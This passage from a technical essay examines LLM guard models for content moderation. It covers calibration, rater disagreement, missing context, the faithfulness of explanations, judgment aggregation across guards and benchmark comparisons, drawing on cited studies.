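Here |Bₘ| is the number of verdicts in band m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 20 with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The error is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16%.

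In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this error for nine guards on public test sets. WildGuard had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. Liu and colleagues note that an error above 10% typically counts as poor. Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

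The calibration error also varied greatly between test sets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. Policy differences may explain part of this. The Qwen team found that WildGuard suits Aegis's policy but is too restrictive for OpenAI's set. WildGuard's calibration error on Aegis is 12.0%. If a guard confidently applies one policy and the tester labels by another, the guard will look overconfident, so its measured calibration depends on the labels as well as the guard.

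Attempts to correct the scores had mixed results. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. Liu and colleagues chose the constant for each guard on one test set, XSTest, and used it on the other test sets. This lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another method, which estimates a guard's bias from its output for an almost empty input, lowered Llama Guard 3's error on prompts slightly but raised its error on responses from 24.0% to 30.6%.

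In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu got much better results from temperature scaling with general-purpose language models. The six models averaged 94% confidence but only 74% accuracy. Choosing one constant per model cut the calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size. Hu chose the constants on half of the test items and measured the error on the other half, which came from the same mix of sources. The contrast with Liu and colleagues' results suggests that a correction works best on data like the data used to choose it, although the two studies also tested different models. If so, a vendor can't calibrate a guard once for all its customers, and each host needs the original score to make its own correction.

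Dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models before any correction. Leaving out tests that overlapped with their training data, Hu found an average calibration error of 13% for four guards, against 20.5% for the general models. But a well-calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. OLMo-2-7B, one of the best-calibrated general models, missed 54% of the harmful items.

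The calibration of the large hosted services is harder to judge. *OpenAI Moderation* describes OpenAI's category scores as calibrated probabilities. Liu and colleagues left hosted services out of their study because they believe such scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". A host that relies on a threshold should therefore check it against its own messages. It should also fix the model version, and Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage* shows how. By default the converter uses the latest model, whose scores may be distributed differently from those of the model the developer used to choose the threshold.

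### Disagreement between human raters

All these measurements treat the test set's labels as correct, but people often disagree about what the label should be. When Yin and colleagues had at least three people rate the severity of each of 200 responses, the raters' Fleiss kappa was 0.53. This statistic is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Another statistic, which gives small disagreements less weight than large ones, was 0.67, so many of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels.

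Some of this disagreement is error. A tired rater may misread a response, and a second look would correct it. Other disagreement is systematic and would remain however carefully everyone read. To tell the two apart, researchers need many ratings of each item and some information about the raters. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, has many ratings of each chatbot conversation. It keeps the full spread of votes and records the raters' demographic backgrounds, so researchers can check whether some groups consistently see more harm than others.

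Qwen3Guard's results point to systematic disagreement of another kind. The labels in Aegis and OpenAI's set clearly fit different readings of "controversial". If they differed only through random mistakes, one reading should fit both about equally well. The people who labelled the two sets were following different rules, so labelling each set more carefully under its existing rules would not make them agree.

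Most datasets remove information about annotator disagreement before anyone trains a guard model on them. In the FlexGuard project, a language model proposed a severity tier for each item and human annotators checked it. The proposal matched the human label for only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Each item then got a second check, and a senior annotator settled any remaining differences. Each published item has one tier, whether everyone agreed at once or the senior annotator had to decide.

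Test sets can also leave out disputed items. One of Hu's sources, ToxiGen, has human ratings of toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counted 1 and 2 as acceptable and 4 and 5 as harmful, and excluded items rated 3. Excluding them makes the labels more dependable, but a guard's calibration on the remaining items shows little about how it would handle those people find hardest to judge.

A guard could report disagreement without polling people about every message. The simplest way is to return two results, one under a strict policy and one under a loose policy. Qwen3Guard's three labels already contain this information, since "controversial" means that a message fails the strict policy but passes the loose one. A host that received both results would not have to treat 0.5 as a special value.

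### Whether a poor number is worse than none

Some developers would rather leave out a score than send an unreliable one. WildGuard's converter leaves the field empty, and so does the one for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, because that model's verdict is discrete. A host with no score at least knows that it has to test the guard. Hu's figures show the risk of relying on a bad score. A host that trusted an average confidence of 94% would expect 6 wrong answers in 100 and get 26. If it chose its threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against that of a false block, the threshold would be wrong too.

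However, a score can be useful without being calibrated, as long as higher confidence tends to go with fewer errors. Hu tested this by setting aside, as if for human review, the half of the items on which each general-purpose model was least confident. The average error rate on the other half was 15%, compared with 26% for all items. Temperature scaling doesn't affect this result, because it changes the scores but not their order. A moderation team that can read only some of the verdicts could therefore use even a badly calibrated score to choose which ones to read.

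The benefit depends on the model. Under the same procedure, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong. The guards in Hu's study also varied in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An operator should therefore check on a labelled sample whether sorting by score helps.

Coarse words like those in the alerting format are a possible compromise, since "Likely" implies less precision than 0.94. But if a guard gives most of its verdicts with over 90% confidence, nearly all its flags would be "Likely", and the moderation team could no longer rank them by score. A format could include both the word, for hosts that need a simple rule, and the original number, for hosts that want to sort or recalibrate.

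The objection is strongest against a number with no stated meaning. WildGuard's probability of answering "yes" would be safe enough to send in a field called "uncalibrated confidence", with a note listing any test data used to check it. If the same number were in a general "risk" field, next to Azure's severity divided by 7, the host might compare the two, so it would be better to leave the field empty.

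## The context a safety verdict depends on

Even a well-calibrated guard can misjudge a message when the right verdict depends on something outside the text, which is what "context" means here. The painkiller exchange gives an example of each main kind of context.

| Context | How it could change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Earlier turns | The question is urgent if the user has just written that a friend swallowed a whole packet |
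| Prompt or response | A sentence stating the dangerous amount may be harmless in a user's message but a violation in the assistant's reply |
| User's role | A nurse may need the amount to recognise an overdose |
| Service | The nurses' service allows amounts, while the teenagers' app prohibits them |
| Language | A crisis line helps only users who speak the same language as its staff |
| Jurisdiction | An emergency number that works in one country may fail in another |
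| Policy version | A reply may break the app's current rules but not last year's |

A safety verdict can also depend on the relationship between the sender and the recipient. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message may be grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, or about a surprise present if it comes from an older sibling. A guard that receives only those words has to give the same verdict in both cases. The researchers know of no public dataset of grooming examples that pairs identical messages in this way, so developers have no ready-made test for this mistake.

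### Missing context and unrecorded context

A guard that checks an AI agent's proposed actions may not receive all the context it needs. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests several ways of checking these actions. In one setup, a language model sees only the action and a policy that tells it to prefer the least disruptive option. It can't apply that rule reliably without knowing what else is running or what the alternatives are. In another, the same model also receives the full state of the system.

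Facts about the outside world can also be missing. Mozilla.ai tested guards on answers to refugees and asylum seekers. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* reports that guards given only the text often passed answers they had no way to verify. The text alone doesn't show whether an aid organisation exists or whether a law is current in a given country.

At a 2026 conference session, 35 participants compared guards that had tools such as web search with guards that had none. The two kinds gave the same verdict 90% of the time. But the participants chose their own cases, and one of the underlying models, GPT-5 Nano, rarely used its tools, so this agreement doesn't show that tools are unnecessary. Search results sometimes raised a guard's score and sometimes lowered it. In one case, a search found a factual error and the verdict changed from "pass" to "borderline". A verdict recorded only as "pass"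 doesn't show whether the guard checked the facts.

Other context affects the judgment but isn't recorded in the verdict. GuardrailOutput has no dedicated field for the policy, so someone who compares gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts on the same reply from the nurses' service and the teenagers' app might not realise that the policies differed, and might conclude that the guard is inconsistent.

The host has to send more when context is missing, and the format needs a place for context that was used but not recorded. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a guard for mental-health chatbots that records what it used. Anyone can recompute each decision from sixteen facts and a named rule written by clinicians. A reviewer who disagrees can see whether the problem is a fact or the rule. The recorded facts may still be wrong, however, and the project has no clinicians' labels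 to check them against.

### Judging a question and judging its answer

A host can check the user's question, the assistant's answer, or both. Artificial Analysis points out that blocking a question early saves the cost of running the main model. Some guards judge the question and the answer in a single call. This is convenient, but a host that reads only the overall result can't tell whether the guard flagged the question, the answer, or both.

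Suppose WildGuard judges the painkiller question harmful. The table shows plausible values of WildGuard's three signals for three replies, and the decision each service's policy calls for.

| The assistant's reply | Harmful request | Refusal | Harmful response | `valid` | Nurses' service | Teenagers' app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the dangerous amount | Yes | No | Yes | False | Show | Block |
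| Withholds the amount and gives a crisis line | Yes | Yes | No | False | Show | Show |
| Explains where the packet lists the safe dose | Yes | No | No | False | Show | Show |

A harmful request alone makes `valid` false, so an app that checks the finished exchange and acts on this field would hide the crisis line from the teenager.

The app can avoid this mistake because, according to *WildGuard*, the converter keeps all three signals in the category list. If the app reads only the signal for a harmful response, it makes the right decision about every reply in the table. The nurses' service would still block the amount, because WildGuard had no information that the user was a nurse and no field in its verdict can supply it.

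Other guards in any-guardrail set the same field by different rules. According to *Qwen3Guard*, the guard judges the prompt if it receives only a prompt, and judges only the response if it receives both. *Qwen3Guard-Stream* documents a version that judges the prompt and then each token (a word or part of a word) of the response, and reports the worst result. If all three guards classify the question as harmful and the refusal as harmless, `valid` is true with Qwen3Guard and false with the other two. A developer who switched guards could change what the teenager sees even though the guards classify both texts the same way.

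The same distinction matters for agents, whose risk can also build up over several actions. *StepGuard* (2026) includes a case where the context contains malicious intent but the agent's actions remain safe. Its guard labels the behaviour and the source of the risk separately, so a host could let the safe action proceed and still record the attempted attack.

### An empty conversation judged safe

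A guard can return "safe" without having examined anything. *Qwen3Guard Guardrails*, a setup guide for a gateway called AISIX that sits between applications and AI models, documents how this happens:

1. The gateway gives its checking script the assistant's reply without the user's request.
2. A simple script sends that reply to Qwen3Guard as a conversation with one assistant message.
3. Qwen3Guard's template builds the model's input from the first system or user message onward. This conversation has neither, so the template produces an empty one.
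4. The model finds nothing wrong with the empty conversation and answers "Safe", whatever the reply contained.

An operator could easily miss the fault because the guard's server is running, each check returns a readable answer, and the script reports no error. A quick test with a harmful question would also suggest that everything works, because harmful questions arrive as user messages and are still blocked. The guide recommends testing the response check separately, with a stand-in for the main model that always returns text the guard should block.

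The guide's solution is to put a user message containing only "N/A" before the reply. Qwen3Guard then classifies the reply as an answer to "N/A". It still reports whether the reply is a refusal, but the guide's script ignores that line because it is meaningless without the real question. Some harmful replies are also hard to recognise without the question, since a reply such as "Yes, double that" could be about flour or tablets.

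A host could also detect the fault from the `usage` field of GuardrailOutput, which can hold the amount of text the guard processed. If the guard keeps receiving an empty conversation, the input count will be the same for a one-word reply as for a long essay.

### Experiments that change only the context

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *CASE-Bench* that context significantly changes people's judgments of whether an assistant should answer a question. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page about the released data, each of 450 questions appears once in a safe context and once in an unsafe one, and about 21 people judged each combination. Seven language models matched the majority in 78% to 89% of cases. Sun and colleagues note that commercial models in particular often disagreed with people when the context was safe.

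Four other studies hold the main text or action fixed and measure how much the context changes the result. *DailySafe* (2026) varies the conversation history, and *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) varies what the judge is told about the user. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) adds documents like those a chatbot retrieves to help it answer. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) translates the user's request.

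| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DailySafe* | One earlier message, which kept or removed a danger | The final request, images and earlier replies | 60 cases, with 180 trials per assistant and version | Assistants supported the plan in 3–17% of trials with the danger and 71–85% without it |
| Kempermann and colleagues | Whether the judge saw a profile of the user | The assistant's advice | Health and finance questions, three assistants | For highly vulnerable users, the safety score fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 |
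| She and colleagues | Whether five Wikipedia passages accompanied a question | The harmful question | 6,795 questions, five guards | 10.9% of verdicts changed on average |
| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | The language of the user's request | The agent's action and its history | 1,220 actions, 19 guards | Up to 12.1% of a guard's verdicts changed |

In one case from *DailySafe*, the user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. An earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres, so the same final request is dangerous in one version and fine in the other. The study tested assistants rather than guards, but a guard that receives only the last message would have to give the same verdict on both versions.

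Sending the whole history can introduce other errors. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the same ambiguous cybersecurity requests after different invented conversations. The assistants fully complied 57.8% of the time when the earlier replies were refusals and 81.0% when they were acceptances.

The effect of a user profile on a safety rating depends on how vulnerable the user is. For users with low vulnerability, Kempermann and colleagues found that a language model judge rated the advice as equally safe or slightly safer when it had the profile. For highly vulnerable users, adding up to five personal facts to the question improved the advice somewhat, but the scores with and without the profile still differed by about one point. No experts checked the model's ratings, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

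In the experiment by She and colleagues, harmless Wikipedia passages changed guards' verdicts on harmful questions. The passages should not have mattered, since the questions were still harmful, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the questions. A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes. With harmless questions that sounded alarming, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages seem to push guards towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes them miss some real violations.

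Telling the guards to ignore the passages helped only a little. It reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five guards when they judged questions, but for four of the five it raised the share of changes that were mistakes. If an operator tests a guard on questions alone and then adds retrieved documents, the measured error rates may not apply.

Changing the language of a request affected some guards much more than others. As a control, Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the spacing. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 1.6% of its verdicts in the control and 12.1% when the request was in Swahili. The best general-purpose models changed by about one percentage point at most. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had significant losses of recall, while open guards with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more harmless actions. The effect on individual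 requests was sometimes much larger than the average. After one request for a Paris hotel was translated into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to 92%. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so the results for those languages depend on automated checks of the translations.

A guard's stability isn't always a sign of good judgment. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable guard in the study, gave the same 3,660 verdicts with and without the user's request. That worked well here because the agent's history contained enough information. It would work badly if only the request showed whether the user wanted an agent to delete a folder.

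Guards can also fail to use relevant context they receive. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges, including some built for this. The judges could use new information, but they rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their default judgments. A host that sends the user's role still has to test whether the guard uses it.

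### Whether the request record is enough

A reasonable objection to adding context to a verdict is that context belongs in the request. The host assembled the request, so it already has the conversation, the user's role and the policy. Copying them into the verdict would take space and spread private information, and the guard usually can't confirm the user's role.

This is right as long as the request and the verdict stay linked. A host that acts on a verdict immediately has both. But a dashboard may receive only the verdicts, or the operator may delete conversations after a month and keep the verdicts for a year. A shared identifier solves the first problem if the dashboard's users can access the requests. The second problem also affects audits, and an identifier can't solve it unless some description of the context is kept after the conversation is deleted.

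Even a permanent link to the host's request may not be enough. In the AISIX fault, the host's record would contain the assistant's whole reply, although none of it reached the guard model. The record needs to describe the input after the guard's template has processed it. A cryptographic fingerprint of that input would take little space and wouldn't reproduce the conversation. If hundreds of different replies had the same fingerprint, the operator would know that the replies weren't reaching the guard model.

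The verdict could then remain short. For the teenager's exchange, it might record that the guard judged the response, received the question but no earlier turns or user role, and applied version 12 of the app's policy. An identifier and a fingerprint would link the verdict to the full request. A moderator could see from the verdict that the guard didn't know the user's age, without opening a private conversation.

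## The reasons behind a verdict

A moderator at the teenagers' app may know exactly what text the guard received and still not know why the guard blocked it. A moderator who asks why can mean any of four things. Suppose the guard has blocked a reply that states a dangerous amount of the painkiller.

- The rule is the clause of the policy that the reply broke, say a rule 7 against giving overdose amounts.
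- The evidence is the words that broke it, here the sentence with the amount.
- The cause is whatever in the model's processing produced the answer. The guard may have reacted to the word "overdose", in which case it might also block a reply that only gives a poison helpline.
- The justification is an argument that a person can check and dispute, for example that rule 7 prohibits amounts and the reply contains one.

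A verdict can supply some of these without the others.

| Part of the verdict | Rule | Evidence | Cause | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category code, such as "S11" | Only the general type of harm | No | No | No |
| Matched-rule identifier, such as "rule 7" | Yes, together with the policy version | No | Only if ordinary code applied the rule | In part: a person can argue that the rule doesn't apply |
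| Marked text span | No | Yes | Only if tests show that the verdict depends on those words | In part: a person can argue that the words are harmless |
| Free-text explanation | If the guard mentions it | If the guard quotes it | Not reliably | Yes |

The cause of a verdict is the hardest kind of reason to supply. A simple word filter blocks a text whenever a listed word appears, so the rule identifier gives the cause exactly. When a language model returns "rule 7", the identifier is only more generated text, and something else may have triggered the block.

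### How many guards explain their verdicts

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models and found that only four explain their verdicts: Alibaba's Octopus, two sizes of Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The sample leaves out some research guards that also give explanations, such as *OmniGuard* (2025), which returns a verdict, a list of categories and a written critique as separate outputs. Still, a format without an explanation field would lose no explanations from the other 14 models tested.

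When a guard does explain its verdict, the explanation may not point to the right evidence. For each item in the test, three language models marked the passages that supported its label. Wu and colleagues then measured the word overlap between each guard's explanations and those passages. The best F1 score was 14.9%. In one case, Octopus correctly flagged a prompt, the assistant's reasoning and its reply, but its explanations did not identify the unsafe content in any of them.

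The low scores partly reflect how the test is scored. If it compares the whole explanation, a guard that writes 100 words and quotes an eight-word passage perfectly gets only 2 × 8 ÷ (100 + 8), or about 15%. A separate field for marked spans would make such a test fairer and save moderators from searching a paragraph for the quotation.

### Accuracy with and without written reasoning

One argument for having a guard write out its reasoning is that this makes the verdict more accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested this by training the same base model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) made a similar comparison with a larger model, which it also tested on custom policies unlike the one in the training data. The table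 gives average F1 as a percentage.

| Study | Base model | Test | Verdict only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na | Llama-3.2-1B | Standard safety sets | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Na | T5-base | Standard safety sets | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Standard safety sets | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Custom policies | 84.5 | 87.8 |

Na gives the T5 result less weight because part of that gap may come from how T5 generates text. The other rows are fairly consistent. Reasoning adds little or nothing when the policy is familiar and somewhat more when it is new. This is plausible, since a guard that has seen thousands of examples under one policy can recognise a violation directly, but with a new policy it has to work out how the policy applies.

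Some of the benefit also comes from training a model to reason, even when it doesn't reason about each message. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model to work with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it scored 84.7 on the standard sets, better than the model that had never learned to reason. On custom policies, turning reasoning on raised its score from 85.5 to 86.8.

The training method matters too. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) found that adding reasoning with ordinary training cut a guard's F1 on ToxicChat from 81.3 to 52.6. The score rose to 83.3 when they changed the training so that the long reasoning no longer outweighed the short final label. Na used ordinary training, so a better method might have helped the reasoning version.

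Na's own guard, LeanGuard, writes no text. It has 395 million parameters and scored 82.9 with about a hundredth of the computation a reasoning guard uses. Its confidence scores were also more useful. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of violations and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's confidence tended towards 0 or 1, which made items hard to rank. The two guards also differ in architecture, so reasoning may not be the whole cause, but a vendor that adds explanations should check how they affect its scores.

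### What re-sampling the reasoning shows

A language model usually writes different reasoning each time it is given the same input. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also examined the guard's internal state as it wrote, using a simple classifier trained to read the verdict from the final state. The classifier gave harmful content an average confidence of 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard has mostly decided before it writes anything, and that the reasoning justifies that decision.

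The re-sampling result alone doesn't establish this, because a guard that depended on its reasoning would also give stable verdicts if it reached the same conclusion each time. The internal measurements are better evidence, but the most direct test would be to replace the guard's reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and see whether the verdict changed.

At that 5% rate, an app that checked a million messages a day would have about 50,000 whose verdict could depend on which version of the reasoning the guard happened to write. The senders would have good grounds for asking for a second look, but the app can't identify those messages if it stores only one verdict for each.

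For accuracy, then, an operator with a fixed and familiar policy can reasonably choose a guard that gives only verdicts. An explanation may still help someone who wants to dispute a block. Na likewise limits the claim to accuracy and robustness, and notes that an operator can audit a written rationale even if it never changes a verdict.

### Whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the verdict. The way many guards learn to explain their verdicts gives reason to doubt that their explanations are faithful. Sreedhar and colleagues, for instance, gave a larger model each training example with its correct label and asked why the label was right. A guard trained on the answers learns to write a good defence of a label, which may have little to do with what led to the verdict.

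In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tried to reduce this problem when they built training data for LEG, a small guard that marks the words behind its verdict. They asked a language model two leading questions about every prompt: why it was safe and why it was unsafe. They kept the words the model cited only if it rejected the false premise and the same words appeared in both answers.

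Some explanations don't support the verdict they accompany. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe guards that identify a harm in their reasoning and then return "safe", and others that reason towards "safe" and then return "unsafe". They check separately whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, and an explanation can pass one check but fail the other.

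ARBITER, a guard built by Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, gives an idea of how common mismatches between reasoning and verdict can be. It writes the best case for "safe", the best case for "unsafe" and then a short deliberation between them. Two people read the results for 200 prompts and found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. In the other 15%, a moderator would need to see the deliberation as well as the label to notice that something was wrong.

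ARBITER also cites the phrases that made a prompt unsafe, and these did better in a test of whether they affected the verdict. Islam and colleagues took harmful prompts that ARBITER had caught, deleted the phrases it cited and ran ARBITER again. Its average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. This shows that the verdict depended on those phrases but not how, because deleting "a bomb" from a question about building one also makes the question harmless, and any competent guard should then change its answer. Deleting other words of similar length would be a useful comparison.

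Better verdicts don't guarantee better explanations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied guards that judge memes. They split each explanation into single claims about the picture and checked each claim against it. When one 7-billion-parameter model explained its verdicts directly, the pictures supported 73% to 81% of its claims, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, a method that lets the model inspect the picture with tools raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 66.4% to 78.9%, but the share of supported claims fell from 73.3% to 71.4%. Some guards correctly called a meme harmful but named the wrong target.

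When Wang and colleagues trained a guard by rewarding claims that the picture supported, the share of supported claims rose to between 94% and 98%, and accuracy stayed close to that of the tool-using method. They used the same kind of check for the reward and the test, so the guard may have learned partly to satisfy the checker. Even a perfect score would show only that the explanation describes the picture correctly, not that it identifies what caused the verdict.

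### Contesting a decision and correcting a guard

A format that drops explanations loses something of value, even if they are often unfaithful to what happened inside the model. Someone who contests a decision needs a justification, which they can test whatever its origin.

Suppose the teenagers' app blocks a reply that gives the recommended dose printed on the packet. If the verdict is "unsafe, S11", a user who complains can only say that it seems wrong. If the verdict cites rule 7 and marks the sentence with the dose, the user can point out that the rule prohibits overdose amounts and the sentence gives a safe one. This shows that the block was a mistake, even if it was actually triggered by the word "tablets".

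A false explanation can help in the same way. If it states that the user has already taken 20 tablets, but the conversation contains no such statement, a reviewer can find the mistake in seconds. However, a reviewer who doesn't check may trust a wrong decision more because it comes with a fluent explanation.

Correcting the guard, however, requires knowing what caused the verdict. An operator who believes the written explanation might rewrite rule 7 to exempt safe doses, and the guard would still block every reply containing the word "tablets". To find the cause, the operator has to experiment, for example by replacing that word and running the guard again. The explanation can at most suggest what to try first. The experiment also requires the original input and the same version of the model.

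Explanations don't have to accompany every verdict. Na suggests producing a rationale only when someone asks for an audit trail. If a separate model writes it afterwards, it may be a good justification but can't be a record of the original judgment. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) ties the explanation more closely to the judgment. Its guard, LR-GUARD, reasons in compact internal representations and can reconstruct a readable explanation from them on request. When handling one message at a time, it is 19.4 times as fast as the guard it learned from. The reconstructed explanations closely resemble that guard's written reasoning, but this isn't evidence that they are faithful to LR-GUARD's own reasoning. To get an explanation later, an operator would also have to store either the internal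 representations or the input and the exact model.

Some complaints don't need a written explanation. A rule identifier and the positions of the marked words would have been enough to settle the complaint about the recommended dose.

### The discursive dilemma

Reasons also matter when several guards judge the same item and the host takes a vote. Suppose a policy blocks content only if it is both usable and seriously harmful, and an assistant has written a reply about mixing two cleaning products. Guard A rates the instructions as usable and the gas as dangerous. Guard B rates the instructions as usable but the gas as merely unpleasant. Guard C rates the gas as dangerous but the instructions as too vague to follow.

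| | Usable? | Seriously harmful? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | Yes | Yes | Block |
| Guard B | Yes | No | Allow |
| Guard C | No | Yes | Allow |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Allow |

Most of the guards would allow the reply. But most rate it usable and most rate it seriously harmful, and the policy requires a block when a reply is both. Each guard applied the policy correctly to its own answers, so the conflict comes entirely from the voting.

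This is the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces its modern study to Kornhauser and Sager's work on courts in 1986 and its first mathematical treatment to List and Pettit in 2002. In the standard example, three judges decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), the problem extends beyond majority voting to every method of combining judgments that meets a number of desirable conditions.

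Even if the format keeps every guard's verdict, the record would read "block, allow, allow", which doesn't show the conflict. A guard that allows the reply may have judged it only usable, only harmful, or neither, so B and C could have reached their verdicts in 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, all of which produce the same record. In two of the nine, one guard judges the reply only usable and the other only harmful, so the majorities on the reasons require a block. In the other seven, the vote on the reasons agrees with the vote on the verdicts.

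The host also can't give a reason for its decision that a majority of the guards accepted. Two guards found the instructions usable and two found the gas dangerous, so the host can't say it allowed the reply because the instructions were unusable or because the gas was harmless. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes this as a general feature of voting on conclusions, which leaves the reasons unspecified.

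The host could instead have the guards vote on each reason, then apply the policy to the results. Suppose each guard answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the content is both usable and seriously harmful, voting on verdicts blocks it 70% of the time and voting on reasons blocks it 80% of the time. If it is usable but not seriously harmful, voting on verdicts wrongly blocks it 7% of the time and voting on reasons 9%. Voting on reasons is therefore better here when misses are much worse than false blocks.

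When a policy blocks a message only if several conditions all hold, a vote on the reasons is always at least as strict as a vote on the verdicts. As *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out, whenever a majority finds that both conditions hold, there must also be a majority for each of them. If either condition is enough, the vote on the verdicts is at least as strict. Suppose a policy blocks any message that contains a threat or an insult, and one guard finds only a threat, another finds only an insult, and a third finds neither. Two of the three guards would block the message, but only one finds a threat and only one finds an insult, so a vote on the reasons lets it through.

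Voting on reasons has serious drawbacks. It can produce a decision that most of the guards reject, as with the cleaning products, which an operator may find hard to defend. The outcome also depends on how the author divides the policy into questions. If "usable" were split into whether the steps are complete and whether they are correct, the vote could only become stricter, although the policy would mean the same thing. The method may also fail to give a single answer, as *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes. With two guards, for instance, a question can end in a tie.

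A more practical objection is that guards may be worse at giving reasons than at giving verdicts. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the larger PolyGuard model had the best F1 for judging prompts, at 91.2%, but only 16.6% for identifying the type of risk. The mismatch between its taxonomy and the test's may explain part of the low score. Still, a vote on reasons would make little sense if the guards' reasons were that unreliable. Many guards also can't be included in the vote, because they have no way to report whether content is usable.

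A host could use both methods if each guard returned its two answers along with its verdict. The host could follow the majority verdict when the methods agreed and send the item to a person when they disagreed. The reviewer of the cleaning-products reply would then know to check how dangerous the gas is and whether someone could follow the instructions.

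## Comparing guard models from different vendors

Most companies will choose one guard model rather than run several and take a vote. A shared format helps them compare vendors by putting every guard's verdicts in the same fields, but a useful comparison also requires comparable meaning and performance. Two guards have comparable meaning if the same value stands for the same judgment. Their performance is comparable only if someone has tested both on the same items, with labels that fit the policy each guard was applying.

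GuardrailOutput puts every guard's result in the same format, but its `valid` field means something different for each guard. The field is false if Llama Guard matches a message to one of its 14 categories, if Qwen3Guard labels it "controversial", or if gpt-oss-safeguard classifies it as breaking the customer's policy. A host that adds up these results is counting different events. Even guards that apply identical rules to the painkiller question could differ in how often they classify such questions correctly, which only a test can show.

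### The benchmark tables in any-guardrail

The table combines Mozilla.ai's current test results from *Llama Guard*, *WildGuard* and *Qwen3Guard*.

| Test set | Measure | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | F1 | 0.841 | 0.816 | 0.798 |
| WildGuardMix | F1 | 0.830 | 0.956 (contaminated) | 0.969 |
| Aegis | F1 | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| JBB (JailbreakBench) | F1 | 0.891 | 0.811 | 0.760 |
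| XSTest | False-positive rate | 2.8% | 1.2% | 12.8% |
| OR-Bench | False-positive rate | 12.6% | 78.9% | 81.4% |

"Contaminated" means that the guard trained on the dataset, as WildGuard did on WildGuardMix. WildGuard has the highest average over the four F1 sets, 0.861, followed by Qwen3Guard with 0.848 and Llama Guard with 0.832. Without WildGuardMix, Llama Guard moves from last to first with 0.832, while WildGuard drops to 0.829 and Qwen3Guard to 0.807. A missing contamination mark is weaker evidence than a mark, because it may only mean that nobody knows what the model trained on.

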